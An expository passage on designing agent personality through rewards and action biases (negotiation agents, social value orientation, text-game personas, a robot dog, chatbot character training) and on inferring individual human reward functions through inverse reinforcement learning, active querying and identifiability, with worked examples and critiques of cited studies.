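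Training began with a neural network that imitated the people in a collection of 5,808 negotiations. Nearly 80% of these had ended in a deal, so the imitator tended to agree to almost anything. An agent that practises only against such a partner has no reason to compromise. Chawla and colleagues therefore trained six agents, one for each combination of the two rewards and three practice partners: the imitator, a selfish agent and a fair agent. A negotiation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure and gave both sides nothing. After training, each agent negotiated with nearly 100 people. The table gives average scores, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

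| Agent's reward | Practice partner | Human's points | Agent's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitator | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5.2% |
| Selfish | Imitator | 4.70 | 5.58 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish | 6.18 | 5.90 | 9.7% |

People's points differed significantly depending on which agent they faced, though the agents' own points did not. People scored highest on average against the agent that had a selfish reward and had practiced with a selfish partner. Chawla and colleagues think this agent learned to concede because stubbornness had so often left it with nothing. The same selfish reward thus produced a hard bargainer in one training environment and a fairly accommodating one in another, so the reward's name is a poor guide to the personality people will meet.

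The experiment measures the trait separately from the reward, at least in part. The fair reward includes the partner's points, but after the negotiation participants also rated how satisfied they were and how much they liked the agent, and these ratings were not used in training. The fair agents scored significantly higher on both, and the selfish agent with the selfish practice partner came close. However, each participant negotiated only once, and all were native English speakers from the United States, so it is hard to say how stable the impression would be.

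### Social value orientation as an angle

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preferences about how to divide rewards between themselves and others. They represent it as an angle. An angle of 0° means that only one's own reward matters, 45° gives equal place to both, and 90° means that only the others' reward matters. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target angle and penalised it for missing the target:

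θ = arctan(r_others / r_own)

U = r_own − w · |θ_target − θ|

Here r_others is the average reward of the other agents, and w sets how much the target counts. If an agent has 7 and the others average 3, the angle is about 23°, so an agent with a target of 45° misses by about 22° and receives a penalty. With 5 each, the angle is 45° and there is no penalty. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would leave the angle unchanged, so the penalty depends on the proportions between rewards, whereas in Fehr and Schmidt's formula it depends on the size of the gap.

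McKee and colleagues tested this in two games where selfish behaviour harms the whole group. In HarvestPatch, agents pick apples that grow in patches. A patch regrows only while it has at least one apple left, so taking the last one destroys the patch for everyone. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, and an agent has to leave the orchard to clean it. Each population contained 30 agents, who played in groups of five. For each game, the researchers trained 12 populations whose members all had the same target and 80 whose members had different targets. The table shows the groups' total reward and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same.

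| Population | HarvestPatch: total | Equality | Cleanup: total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations of pure altruists earned a lot, but their earnings were very unequal. Most agents worked for the others and a few collected the apples, because some agents had to receive what the rest gave up. Mixed populations with a high average angle avoided this inequality. McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, and the median agent did earn more in mixed populations (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup).

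Some of the mixed populations' advantage may come from a high but not extreme angle rather than from diversity. The best mixed populations averaged 75°, but no uniform populations were at that angle. The only average that occurs in both kinds is 45°, where the difference in total reward was small relative to the variation between populations. The researchers also chose w by testing it on populations of altruists, so the value may not have suited the others equally well.

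This study's measurement of the trait is stronger. McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population for each game and observed it for 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher target angles were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch, and they kept a greater distance from one another, which protected the patches. In Cleanup, agents with higher angles removed more pollution and went to the river while they could still see apples to pick. None of these actions appears in the reward formula, but all are what one would expect of a considerate agent in each game, so the target angle seems to have produced something like a trait. However, the evidence covers only one population per game, and both populations had an average angle of 75°, so it provides little basis for comparing selfish agents with moderate ones.

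### The same angle in a different formula

The follow-up by Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, keeps the angle but changes the reward to

r̂ = r_own · cos θ + r_others · sin θ

The same angle describes a different character under the new formula. At 45°, a 7–3 split is worth (7 + 3) × 0.707 = 7.07, and so is a 5–5 split, so the agent cares about the total, not how it is divided. With a target angle of 45°, the earlier formula penalises the 7–3 split but not the 5–5 split. A social value orientation of 45° therefore describes a utilitarian under the new formula and an egalitarian under the earlier one. At 90°, the new formula leaves out the agent's own reward, whereas the earlier one still counts it. A negative angle produces a competitive agent, whose reward falls when the others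 do well.

Madhushani and colleagues trained agents with angles from −15° to 75° in three two-player games, and from −15° to 90° in a five-player mushroom game. The two-player games have the incentives of the Prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag hunt. In each, agents with higher angles collected more of the resources that stand for cooperation, while a comparison group of purely selfish agents behaved much alike. In the mushroom game, agents with high angles ate more of the mushrooms that reward other players. Agents with low or negative angles ate mushrooms that reward only the eater, and even some that destroy other mushrooms and slightly reduce the eater's own reward. Eating a shared mushroom immediately raises r_others, so these measures are closer to the reward than sparing an apple is. The results confirm that the formula works in several settings, but they are weaker evidence of a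 general trait.

The researchers also tested whether agents with varied personalities make good training partners. They trained new, selfish agents with them, then tested the new agents against unfamiliar opponents. In Stag hunt, where each player should cooperate only if the other does, the new agents learned to adapt to their partner and scored best (0.876 on a scale where 1 is the best result, against 0.856 for agents trained the same way with selfish partners). In the other three games, agents trained with selfish partners did best. In the Prisoner's dilemma, this is partly because each of the varied partners either always cooperated or always defected, and a selfish agent does best to defect against both.

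### A trait as a bias on actions

A designer can also leave the reward alone and change how the agent chooses. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Dynamics*, did this with agents that play text adventures, in which the game describes a scene and the player types what to do. The agents learn an action value Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The method adds a personality term to it:

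Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + k · C(s, a | p)

C is the output of a classifier, a separate language model that labels each action as high (1), neutral (0) or low (−1) in trait p. The coefficient k sets the strength of the bias, and a negative k gives the opposite trait. Suppose an agent values waiting at 4.5 and opening a window at 4.0. If the classifier labels opening the window as high in openness and waiting as neutral, then k = 1 raises the value of opening the window to 5.0, and the agent will open it more often.

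A bias on actions differs from a reward when a trait requires planning. Suppose picking up a key is dull but leads to three steps of exploring new rooms. If each exploring step earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, picking up the key is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44, so an agent with this reward will do it. A bias on actions adds nothing to picking up the key, because that isn't itself an act of curiosity. The agent would prefer an action that is, such as opening the nearest window. However, with a bias, engineers can change k at any time without recomputing a reward for everything the agent has experienced.

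Lim and colleagues gave agents high or low levels of eight traits (the Big Five and three antisocial ones) and trained them on 25 games. In 10 of the games, hardly any agent scored. In the other 15, agents with high openness averaged 6.5 points, those without a personality 5.6, and those with low openness 4.4. No other trait made such a consistent difference, perhaps because these games reward players who try doors and explore.

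The researchers checked the traits by counting how often each agent chose actions that the classifier labelled as high or low in that agent's trait. Fifteen of the sixteen personalities leaned in the intended direction, but agents with high psychopathy chose relatively fewer psychopathic actions than agents with no personality. Most of the tendencies weakened during training. For high Machiavellianism the measure fell from 0.44 to 0.02, presumably because differences in Q grew as the agent learned the game, while the bonus stayed the same size.

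This check is circular because the same classifier both produced the trait and measured it. Lim and colleagues also give the classifier's accuracy as 98.59% in their text, but their results table shows an average of 82.50% over four tests. The classifier scored almost perfectly on two questionnaires they had used to build its training data, but only 51% on essays labelled with their writers' personalities, where guessing would give 33%.

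The agents' movements are a more independent test. In Zork 1, which has 110 locations, agents with high openness visited an average of 1.20 places far from the start, compared with 0.83 for agents without a personality and 0.30 for agents with low openness. This fits the trait well, but agents with high neuroticism visited 1.21 such places, which hardly fits the usual picture of an anxious person.

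Another result shows how much the situation matters when one infers a trait from behaviour. Lim and colleagues found that human players' choices most closely matched those of the high-psychopathy agents, probably because of the games rather than the players' personalities. In Zork 1, for example, the player has to kill a troll to get past it.

### Three sentences of character for a robot dog

In the methods above, a person writes the formula. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PEPA*, have a language model do it. The user describes a robot dog's character in three sentences, and the model turns them into an intrinsic reward, which the system adds to an extrinsic reward for results such as reaching a place or pressing a lift button:

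R_total = R_intrinsic + R_extrinsic

The same state can therefore earn different rewards for different dogs. For example, a walk down the corridor raises an energetic dog's reward and lowers a lazy dog's. The language model also sets an ultimate goal and daily goals. Each evening it reads a record of what happened and adjusts the reward function, for instance by giving more weight to rest or adding a penalty for exploring with a low battery. A planner chooses actions based on the total reward, but it takes several seconds per decision, so the robot itself runs a small network trained to copy the planner's choices.

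Liu and colleagues defined five characters using three of the Big Five traits: Lazy, Playful, Cautious, Working and Curious. Playful and Curious, for example, both have high openness and medium neuroticism, and differ only slightly in conscientiousness. Liu and colleagues gave the language model only the three sentences, not these trait levels.

A real four-legged robot with wheels and an arm used the system in an office building, where it climbed stairs, took the lift and went to recharge by itself. But the comparisons between characters took place in a simulator, because long physical trials were expensive and risky. Each simulated action uses battery power, and the robot fails if its battery runs out. All five characters failed on the first day, but by the third they all completed 24 hours with at least 72% of their battery left.

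Liu and colleagues say that the dogs' behaviour also became more consistent with their characters. For Lazy, the share of actions spent resting rose from 14.5% on the first day to 49.8% on the third. But resting saves power, so the drive for self-preservation alone would be expected to increase it. Playful is more informative, because exploring suits its character but drains its battery. Its share of exploring fell from 29.2% to 17.1%. The language model had set it to stop exploring below 35% battery, then raised the limit to 40% and added a compulsory rest after 30 minutes. Cautious did not explore on any day, although its goals for the third day included short trips on its own floor.

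Some of this adjustment is reasonable, because a dog that never recharged would soon be unable to play. But in DeYoung's terms, the daily updates don't separate traits from adaptations. They rewrite a single reward function, and nothing in the design guarantees that the playful part will remain after many days of battery warnings.

Liu and colleagues also tested each character ten times in the same situation. The shares below use their categories, some of which combine two kinds of action.

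| Character | At home, battery full, in a good mood | Told to explore, battery low | Asked for affection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | Rest 100% | Explore or affection 100% | Explore or affection 80%, rest 20% |
| Playful | Explore 50%, rest 50% | Explore 80%, rest 10%, return or affection 10% | Return or affection 100% |
| Cautious | Rest 80%, think or explore 20% | Think or explore 60%, rest 20%, return or affection 20% | Return or affection 100% |
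| Working | Rest 80%, return or affection 20% | Explore 60%, rest 30%, return or affection 10% | Return or affection 100% |
| Curious | Think 40%, rest 40%, positive emotion 20% | Explore or affection 80%, rest 20% | Explore or affection 100% |

The characters differ most when nobody asks for anything. When asked for affection, four of the five respond the same way every time. The strangest result is that Lazy never rests when told to explore on a low battery, although Liu and colleagues describe it as consistently putting rest first. With only ten trials, a dog that explores in 8 could have a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the difference between 80% for Playful and 60% for Working may well be chance.

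The study has no separate measure of personality. The three sentences shaped the reward, and the researchers then used the same descriptions to judge whether the actions fitted. They could have asked people who had not read the descriptions to watch the five dogs and guess which was which. The survival result also does not show that a character needs its own reward function. A comparison system in which one large language model received the character and chose every action also survived the third day, but it took about 26 seconds per decision instead of 0.15.

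### Character training in language models

Chatbot developers can use the reward model from RLHF for the same purpose. They write a description of a character and ask a person or another language model which of two responses fits it better, instead of asking labellers which they prefer. The rest of the procedure stays the same. This is one form of character training.

If the judge considers only character, the developer has to add a term for usefulness:

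r_total = r_useful + λ · r_trait

In an invented example, a curt answer scores 2.0 for usefulness and 0.2 for warmth, and a friendlier one scores 1.6 and 0.9. With warmth weighted at λ = 0.5, the curt answer wins by 2.10 to 2.05, and at λ = 1 the friendlier one wins by 2.5 to 2.2. Any developer who wants a warm chatbot has to decide how much usefulness to give up for warmth. When a judge picks the better response for a warm assistant, this tradeoff is implicit in the judge's choices.

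Developers can also give a language model a trait without using reward. The simplest way is to describe the character in the prompt, and another is to train the model to imitate dialogues that express it. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, consider prompts brittle and further training resource-intensive. They study steering, which takes fewer resources and adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity while it writes, with one direction for each of the Big Five traits. Steering resembles the bias on actions in text games because it changes what the model produces without changing the rewards it learned to seek.

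Measuring the resulting personality is particularly difficult with language models. Lim and colleagues point to several studies in which models' answers to personality questionnaires depended on how the questions were phrased. A chatbot trained to sound agreeable will also tend to choose agreeable answers, however it behaves elsewhere. If the language model that judged responses in training also grades the finished chatbot, a high grade shows only that the chatbot has learned to meet that model's criteria for the character.

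A better test would put the chatbot in situations that nobody scored for character in training. A chatbot trained to be considerate might have to negotiate over something it has reason to keep, or continue a conversation with a user who urges it to stop acting considerate. People who had not seen the description could then rate what it did, much as participants in the negotiation study rated their opponents.

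## How is one person's reward learned from behaviour and choices?

A robot that serves Ana has to estimate her reward weights from what she does and says. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Here the agent is a person. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a known reward and derives behaviour from it.

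### Fitting weights to demonstrations

Most methods repeat the same few steps:

1. Propose a set of reward weights.
2. Predict how a person with those weights would behave.
3. Compare the prediction with the demonstrations.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and return to step 2.

Early work assumed that demonstrators act optimally. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good, so optimality alone cannot identify a useful reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) narrowed the search by treating the reward as a weighted sum of known features, the form that Ana's robot uses.

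Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave every possible route a probability:

P(ξ | w) = e^(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Here ξ is a route and φ(ξ) its summed features. Z(w) is the sum of e^(w · φ) over all possible routes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the usual choice model applied to every route the person could have taken, with β absorbed into the weights. The resulting distribution is the most spread out (it has the highest entropy) of all those whose average features match the demonstrations. The derivation is exact when each action has only one possible outcome. The original version for uncertain outcomes was a heuristic, and Ziebart later developed an alternative.

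The best weights are those that make the demonstrations most probable. The logarithm of their probability, per demonstration, is

w · φ̄ − log Z(w),

where φ̄ is the average of the demonstrated features. The slope of this expression is the demonstrated average minus the average that the current weights predict. Step 4 therefore raises the weight on any feature that the demonstrations contain more of than predicted, and lowers the weight on any feature they contain less of.

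Suppose Ana carries the mug ten times, taking route B eight times and route A twice. The program starts with both weights at zero, so it predicts that she will take each route half the time.

| Average over routes | Distance to laptop | Distance to person |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 2.16 | 1.70 |
| Predicted | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Difference | +0.36 | −0.30 |

Adding the differences to the weights gives 0.36 and −0.30, and the predicted share of route B rises from 50% to 68%. After more rounds, the weights settle at about 0.68 and −0.57, and the predicted share reaches 80%, matching Ana's choices.

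The fit is perfect, but the negative weight implies that Ana likes hot coffee close to her. Weights of 1.46 and 0.36, which keep her true ratio of about four to one, also predict 80%. Two routes in one room are not enough to separate these explanations. A third route that kept well away from both the laptop and Ana would help, because the two sets of weights give different predictions of how often she would take it.

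A real robot arm has too many possible routes to add up, so *Robots That Know What to Ask* estimates Z from a sample of them.

### A probability for every reward

The maximum-entropy fit returns one set of weights, with no indication of how many others would have done as well. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping a probability for every candidate reward and updating it as evidence arrives. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the rule as

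p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D).

The prior p(r) is the probability of reward r before any evidence, and the likelihood p(D | r) is the probability that a person with that reward would produce the observed behaviour D. Dividing by p(D) makes the results add up to one.

Take a robot whose owner has either Ana's weights or Ben's, with a prior of 50% for each. The robot shows the owner two new routes. Summed over its steps, route D stays 1.67 metres further from the laptop than route C and comes 1.67 metres closer to the person. Ana's weights put D ahead by 0.8 × 1.67 − 0.2 × 1.67 = 1, and Ben's weights put it behind by 1. With β = 2, somebody like Ana picks D with probability sigmoid(2) = 0.88, and somebody like Ben picks it with probability sigmoid(−2) = 0.12. If the owner picks D, the probability of Ana's weights becomes

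0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

A second choice of the same kind raises it to about 98%:

0.88 × 0.88 / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12) = 0.98.

If the second choice contradicts the first, the two cancel and the robot is back at 50%. With β = 1, the same two consistent choices would give only 73% and then 88%, so a robot that assumes too high a β becomes confident too soon. The calculation also treats the second answer as independent evidence, but if the robot repeats its first question, the owner may just remember what they said.

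For a demonstration with many steps, the likelihood needs a probability for each action. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, use

π(a | s) = e^(ηQ*(s, a)) / Σ e^(ηQ*(s, a′)),

where Q* is the total reward that follows an action if all later actions are the best ones, η plays the part of β, and the sum covers the actions available in s. They criticise the 2007 likelihood as an ad hoc choice. In their restatement it contains the top line of this fraction without the bottom one, so an action's value is never compared with the alternatives. Giving every state the same bonus would then make a reward look more probable, although the bonus changes nobody's behaviour.

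Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also put a prior on η, so they estimate the reward and the person's consistency together. Choices alone cannot separate the two, so the prior helps to do so. In their experiments, the policies computed from the estimated rewards scored higher on the demonstrator's own reward than the demonstrator did. Similarly, a robot could carry Ana's coffee in a way that is closer to what she wants than she manages herself.

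### What each kind of feedback reveals

Besides demonstrations, the same update works for any feedback with a likelihood, including corrections, choices and sentences. Each kind provides different information and requires different things from the person.

| Feedback | What it reveals | What it asks of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Which of all possible routes the person takes, so it bears on many features at once | Some skill with the robot, and attention to every feature at the same time |
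| Correction | That a nearby route is better than the present one, and in which direction | Watching the robot and stepping in at the right moment |
| Choice between two | Which option scores higher: at most one bit of information | Watching both options and comparing them |
| Ranking of three | The order of the scores: at most 2.6 bits | Keeping three options in mind |
| Language | Which features matter and often in which direction, but seldom the rate of exchange | Knowing one's preference and finding words for it |

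Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, treat a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. If three options score 2, 1 and 0, with β = 1, the person picks the best option first with probability 0.67 and then the better of the remaining two with probability 0.73, so they give the correct order about 49% of the time. A random order would be correct about 17% of the time.

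Choices take less physical effort than demonstrations, but there is little evidence that they take less mental effort. Researchers often prefer choices because they expect them to be less work. Merker and colleagues compared 12 people who answered questions on a screen with 12 others who had guided a real robot arm by hand. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average physical demand was 3.8 for choices and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for choices and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference was not statistically significant, and most of it disappeared when physical demand was left out.

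Language shows what matters to a person more easily than choices do, but it is worse at conveying how much it matters. Ana can tell the robot in one sentence that the laptop matters, which is why some methods derive masks from instructions. She would struggle to say that one metre of clearance from the laptop is worth four metres from herself, but the robot can work out that rate from a series of her choices.

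### Choosing the next question

In active learning, the system selects its own questions. The usual criterion is expected information gain:

H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

H is entropy, which here measures uncertainty about the weights in bits, and E averages over the answers the person might give. If Ana's and Ben's weights are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit, and the question about routes C and D is expected to remove 0.47 bits of it. After one answer, a second question of the same kind is expected to remove only 0.21 bits. If one route is a metre further than the other from both the laptop and the person, asking about the two routes removes no uncertainty, because Ana and Ben would give the same answer.

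The best question is hard to find because there are so many possible pairs of routes. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search by generating routes from possible preferences. The program draws many sets of weights from its current distribution, keeps the ones that differ most, and plans the best route for each. It then calculates how much information it can expect from the user's choice between each pair of these routes, and shows the user the best pair.

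The program also changes the scene. If the laptop and a phone always lie side by side, no choice of route can show which one the owner wants to protect. So the program simulates different layouts and looks for the one that allows the most informative pair of routes. A similar change would show whether Ana really likes coffee close to her.

Tung and colleagues measured the correlation between learned and true rewards, where 1 is a perfect match. With ten simulated users, the correlation reached 0.998 in a spacecraft-landing game, 0.979 for carrying coffee over a table, and 0.906 for a delivery robot choosing streets. They then asked 25 people to answer six questions per task. The table shows the median correlations for their method and two others.

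| Method | Coffee on a table | Street delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random routes in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variations on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

Every advantage for CRED was significant except the one over random routes in the coffee task. Participants also rated CRED's questions easier to answer, with a median of 6.0 out of 7, against 4.5 for random routes and 5.0 for variations on the best guess.

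Instead of asking these participants for their own tastes, the researchers told them to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, and mentioned that grass might use more energy. The reward used for scoring was more specific. It subtracted 5 for each unit of asphalt, 2 for grass, and 1 for path length. The instructions, as Tung and colleagues describe them, didn't include these numbers, so some of what counted as error may have been people's own views about grass.

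### Questions that show progress

The most informative questions can be unpleasant to answer. Dennler and colleagues point out that information gain favours options the robot cannot choose between because its current estimate of the user's reward scores them equally. As the estimate becomes more accurate, these options become mediocre by the user's own standards. The user keeps seeing poor behaviour and may conclude that the robot isn't learning, even though it is.

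An older search method, CMA-ES, has the reverse problem. It samples behaviours around a central point and moves that point towards the ones the user ranks highest. The options improve from round to round, but they are so similar that people struggle to rank them. Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG, samples many behaviours in the same way, sorts them into clusters, and shows the user the centre of each one.

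They compared the three methods on simulated users who each gave 30 rankings of four options. With 4 features, the alignment between the learned and true weights, averaged over the rounds, was 0.93 for information gain and 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG. With 32 features, it was 0.37 for information gain and 0.52 for CMA-ES-IG, and information gain took about six seconds to compute each question, compared with five milliseconds for CMA-ES-IG.

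Fourteen people then taught their own preferences to two real robots. One was an arm that handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and the other was a small tabletop robot that expressed happiness, sadness or anger by moving its head. In each round, the participants ranked three behaviours.

| Method | Robot adapts to me (0–8) | Easy to use (0–8) | Overall rank (0–2, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
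| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

Participants rated CMA-ES-IG significantly higher in every comparison except the one with information gain on ease of use. But information gain, the method they liked least, may well have learned their preferences best. In simulation, it was more accurate than CMA-ES-IG with both four and eight features, and the handover task had four features and the gesture task six. The study can't confirm this, because the researchers collected only ratings and did not know the participants' true rewards.

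A neural network produced the features by compressing recorded movements into a few numbers. A user's weights on these numbers can identify a good handover, but the numbers don't correspond to anything the user could inspect, such as height or speed.

### Naming the uncertain feature

The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* names the features it is unsure about before it requests new demonstrations. It finds them by checking how much each feature varies across the earlier demonstrations. If the tilt of the cup hardly changes while the distance to the laptop varies widely, the person was probably controlling the tilt and not the distance. Tilts and distances have different scales, so the robot compares each feature's variance with its variance in simulated demonstrations, where some demonstrators attend to the feature and others ignore it.

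Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, giving three demonstrations per task. In one condition the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, in another it first performed the route it thought best, and in a third it only asked for a demonstration. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the true reward of the robot's chosen routes, as a share of the range from worst to best. The reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and fell by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two conditions.

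These effects were small and depended on how the program interpreted the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, the program treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature. Without this adjustment, the result for the same demonstrations was −0.017. When the researchers applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. People did respond to the explanation, since their demonstrations varied more on the features the robot had not named. But the benefit seems to come largely from the program taking into account which feature people were attending to.

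Merker and colleagues use the same diagnosis to choose which pairs of routes to ask about. They edit the distribution that the demonstrations produced, leaving it unchanged for features the person taught well, flattening it for features the person neglected, and concentrating it near zero for features that a language model judges irrelevant. Choosing questions by information gain then favours the neglected features, which are the most uncertain. In simulation, the routes chosen with the edited distribution earned 13.0% more reward than those chosen with standard active learning after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten.

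The study's 12 human participants each answered ten questions per task. Editing the distribution and naming the feature improved the learned reward by similar amounts, and doing both improved it more. Naming the feature also lowered the reported workload from about 25 to about 17. The named feature was always the right one, and a simulated person provided the faulty demonstrations that began each task.

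Directing attention to one feature can hide how much a person values it, which is a particular problem when learning individual tastes. The model assumes that a person who is told to focus on their own distance from the mug ignores everything else. Ana and Ben would then both pick the route that stays further from them, although they disagree about how much that distance matters. Only a difference in how consistently they answered could tell them apart. In simulations where a single feature was in doubt, explained questions helped at first, but the results got worse as more of them followed, because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against others. One participant was also unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature. A robot could begin with focused questions and then ask about trade-offs, but Merker and colleagues do not settle when it should switch, leaving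 that to future work.

### Assigned preferences and people's own

Most of these studies told participants what to want, as Hwang and colleagues did with their two experts.

| Study | Participants | Feedback | Whose preference | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tung and colleagues | 25 | Choices | Assigned | Correlation with the assigned reward |
| Merker and colleagues | 12 | Choices | Assigned | Assigned reward of the chosen routes |
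| *Robots That Know What to Ask* | 12 | Demonstrations | Assigned | Assigned reward of the chosen routes |
| Dennler and colleagues | 14 | Rankings | Own | Participants' ratings |

When researchers assign participants a preference, they can check the learned reward against it. But everyone in such a study is trying to convey the same goal, so the results don't show whether the method can tell one person from another. The participants also know from the start which features matter, whereas somebody with a real preference may discover it only when comparing two routes, or may care about a feature the researchers didn't include. And a sensible designer could have guessed the assigned goals, such as keeping coffee away from a laptop, without asking anybody.

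Assignment also changes what counts as a mistake. Tung and colleagues found a few outliers in the coffee task and suggested that those participants had not followed the instructions. In a study of personal tastes, the same answers might have been the most interesting data. Other tests don't involve people. For its experiments with real robot recordings, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) pairs a successful attempt with a failed one and labels the success as preferred. This may be a reasonable way to learn a task, but the labels don't reflect anyone's personal taste.

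Researchers can measure accuracy without assigning preferences to participants. They could hold back some of each participant's rankings, learn a reward from the rest, and check how well it predicts the held-back ones. They should also test each reward on other participants' rankings. If the reward learned from Ana predicts Ben's rankings as well as it predicts hers, the method has probably learned what most people like in a handover and little that is particular to Ana.

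## What can behaviour not reveal about a person's reward?

A learned reward may predict every one of Ana's held-back rankings and still be wrong about what she wants. A reward function is identifiable if enough of the available evidence could distinguish it from all the alternatives. Ten demonstrations may be too few to tell two rewards apart when a hundred would be enough. But if both rewards predict exactly the same behaviour in every situation the robot observes, no number of demonstrations will distinguish them. The online essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls such explanations "prediction-identical". They have the same likelihood, so Bayesian updating leaves their relative probability the same as in the prior.

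### Different rewards, same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Doubling a reward doesn't change the best policy, and neither does adding a constant to it, provided that all the options last equally long. These two changes are mostly harmless because the person's ranking of outcomes stays the same.

Potential-based shaping is harder to spot. It gives every state s an arbitrary number Υ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

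r̃(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΥ(s′) − Υ(s).

Suppose Ana walks from the kitchen through the hall to the study, where she earns a reward of 1 on arrival. Let γ be 0.9, and let the hall have a potential of 2 and the other rooms 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 |
| Waiting in the hall | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 |
| Hall to study | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −1 |

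The walk is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 1.8 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the shaped one. Any potential added when Ana enters a room is subtracted when she leaves it, so the best policy is the same for both rewards. Anyone who read the shaped rewards as Ana's preferences would wrongly conclude that she loves the hall and hates reaching her study.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that fit one policy. Their demonstrator follows the usual noisy choice model, with β = 1/λ, applied to the long-run value of each action. The observer knows λ, the discount factor, the transition probabilities T and the exact probability π(a | s) of every action in every state. Even then, the reward can be anything of the form

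r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the sum covers all next states s′ and v gives each state any number at all. Each choice of v yields exactly one reward, and v(s) is then the total that the person expects from state s onwards. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent ones, since the four probabilities in each state must sum to one, so 100 remain free. Behaviour shows how attractive an action is overall, but not how much of the attraction lies in the action itself and how much in what it leads to.

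The difference matters when the environment changes. If builders make the kitchen door open into the garage instead of the study, a robot that has stored a reward of 1.8 for "go through the kitchen door" will still value going through it. Under the original reward, going through the door was valuable only because it led to the study.

### Impatient, or not fond of large coffees?

An unknown discount factor adds another ambiguity. Suppose Ben's robot can hand him a small coffee now or a large one in three steps, and he takes the small one. Let the small coffee have a reward of 1.

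| Explanation | γ | Reward of the large coffee | Value of waiting for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben likes large coffees but is impatient | 0.7 | 2 | 0.7³ × 2 = 0.69 |
| Ben is patient but finds a large coffee slightly too much | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9³ × 0.9 = 0.66 |

Waiting is worth less than 1 in both rows, so both predict his choice. Repeating the offer would hardly help distinguish them, because with β = 1 the first row predicts the small coffee 58% of the time and the second 59%. If the large coffee's reward in the second row were 0.941, the two predictions would match to within rounding.

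The robot needs to know which explanation is right, because if it gets a faster coffee machine, it should bring the impatient Ben a large coffee and the patient Ben a small one. It can find out by shortening the delay. A large coffee in one step is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 to the impatient Ben, who will usually take it, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to the patient Ben, who usually won't.

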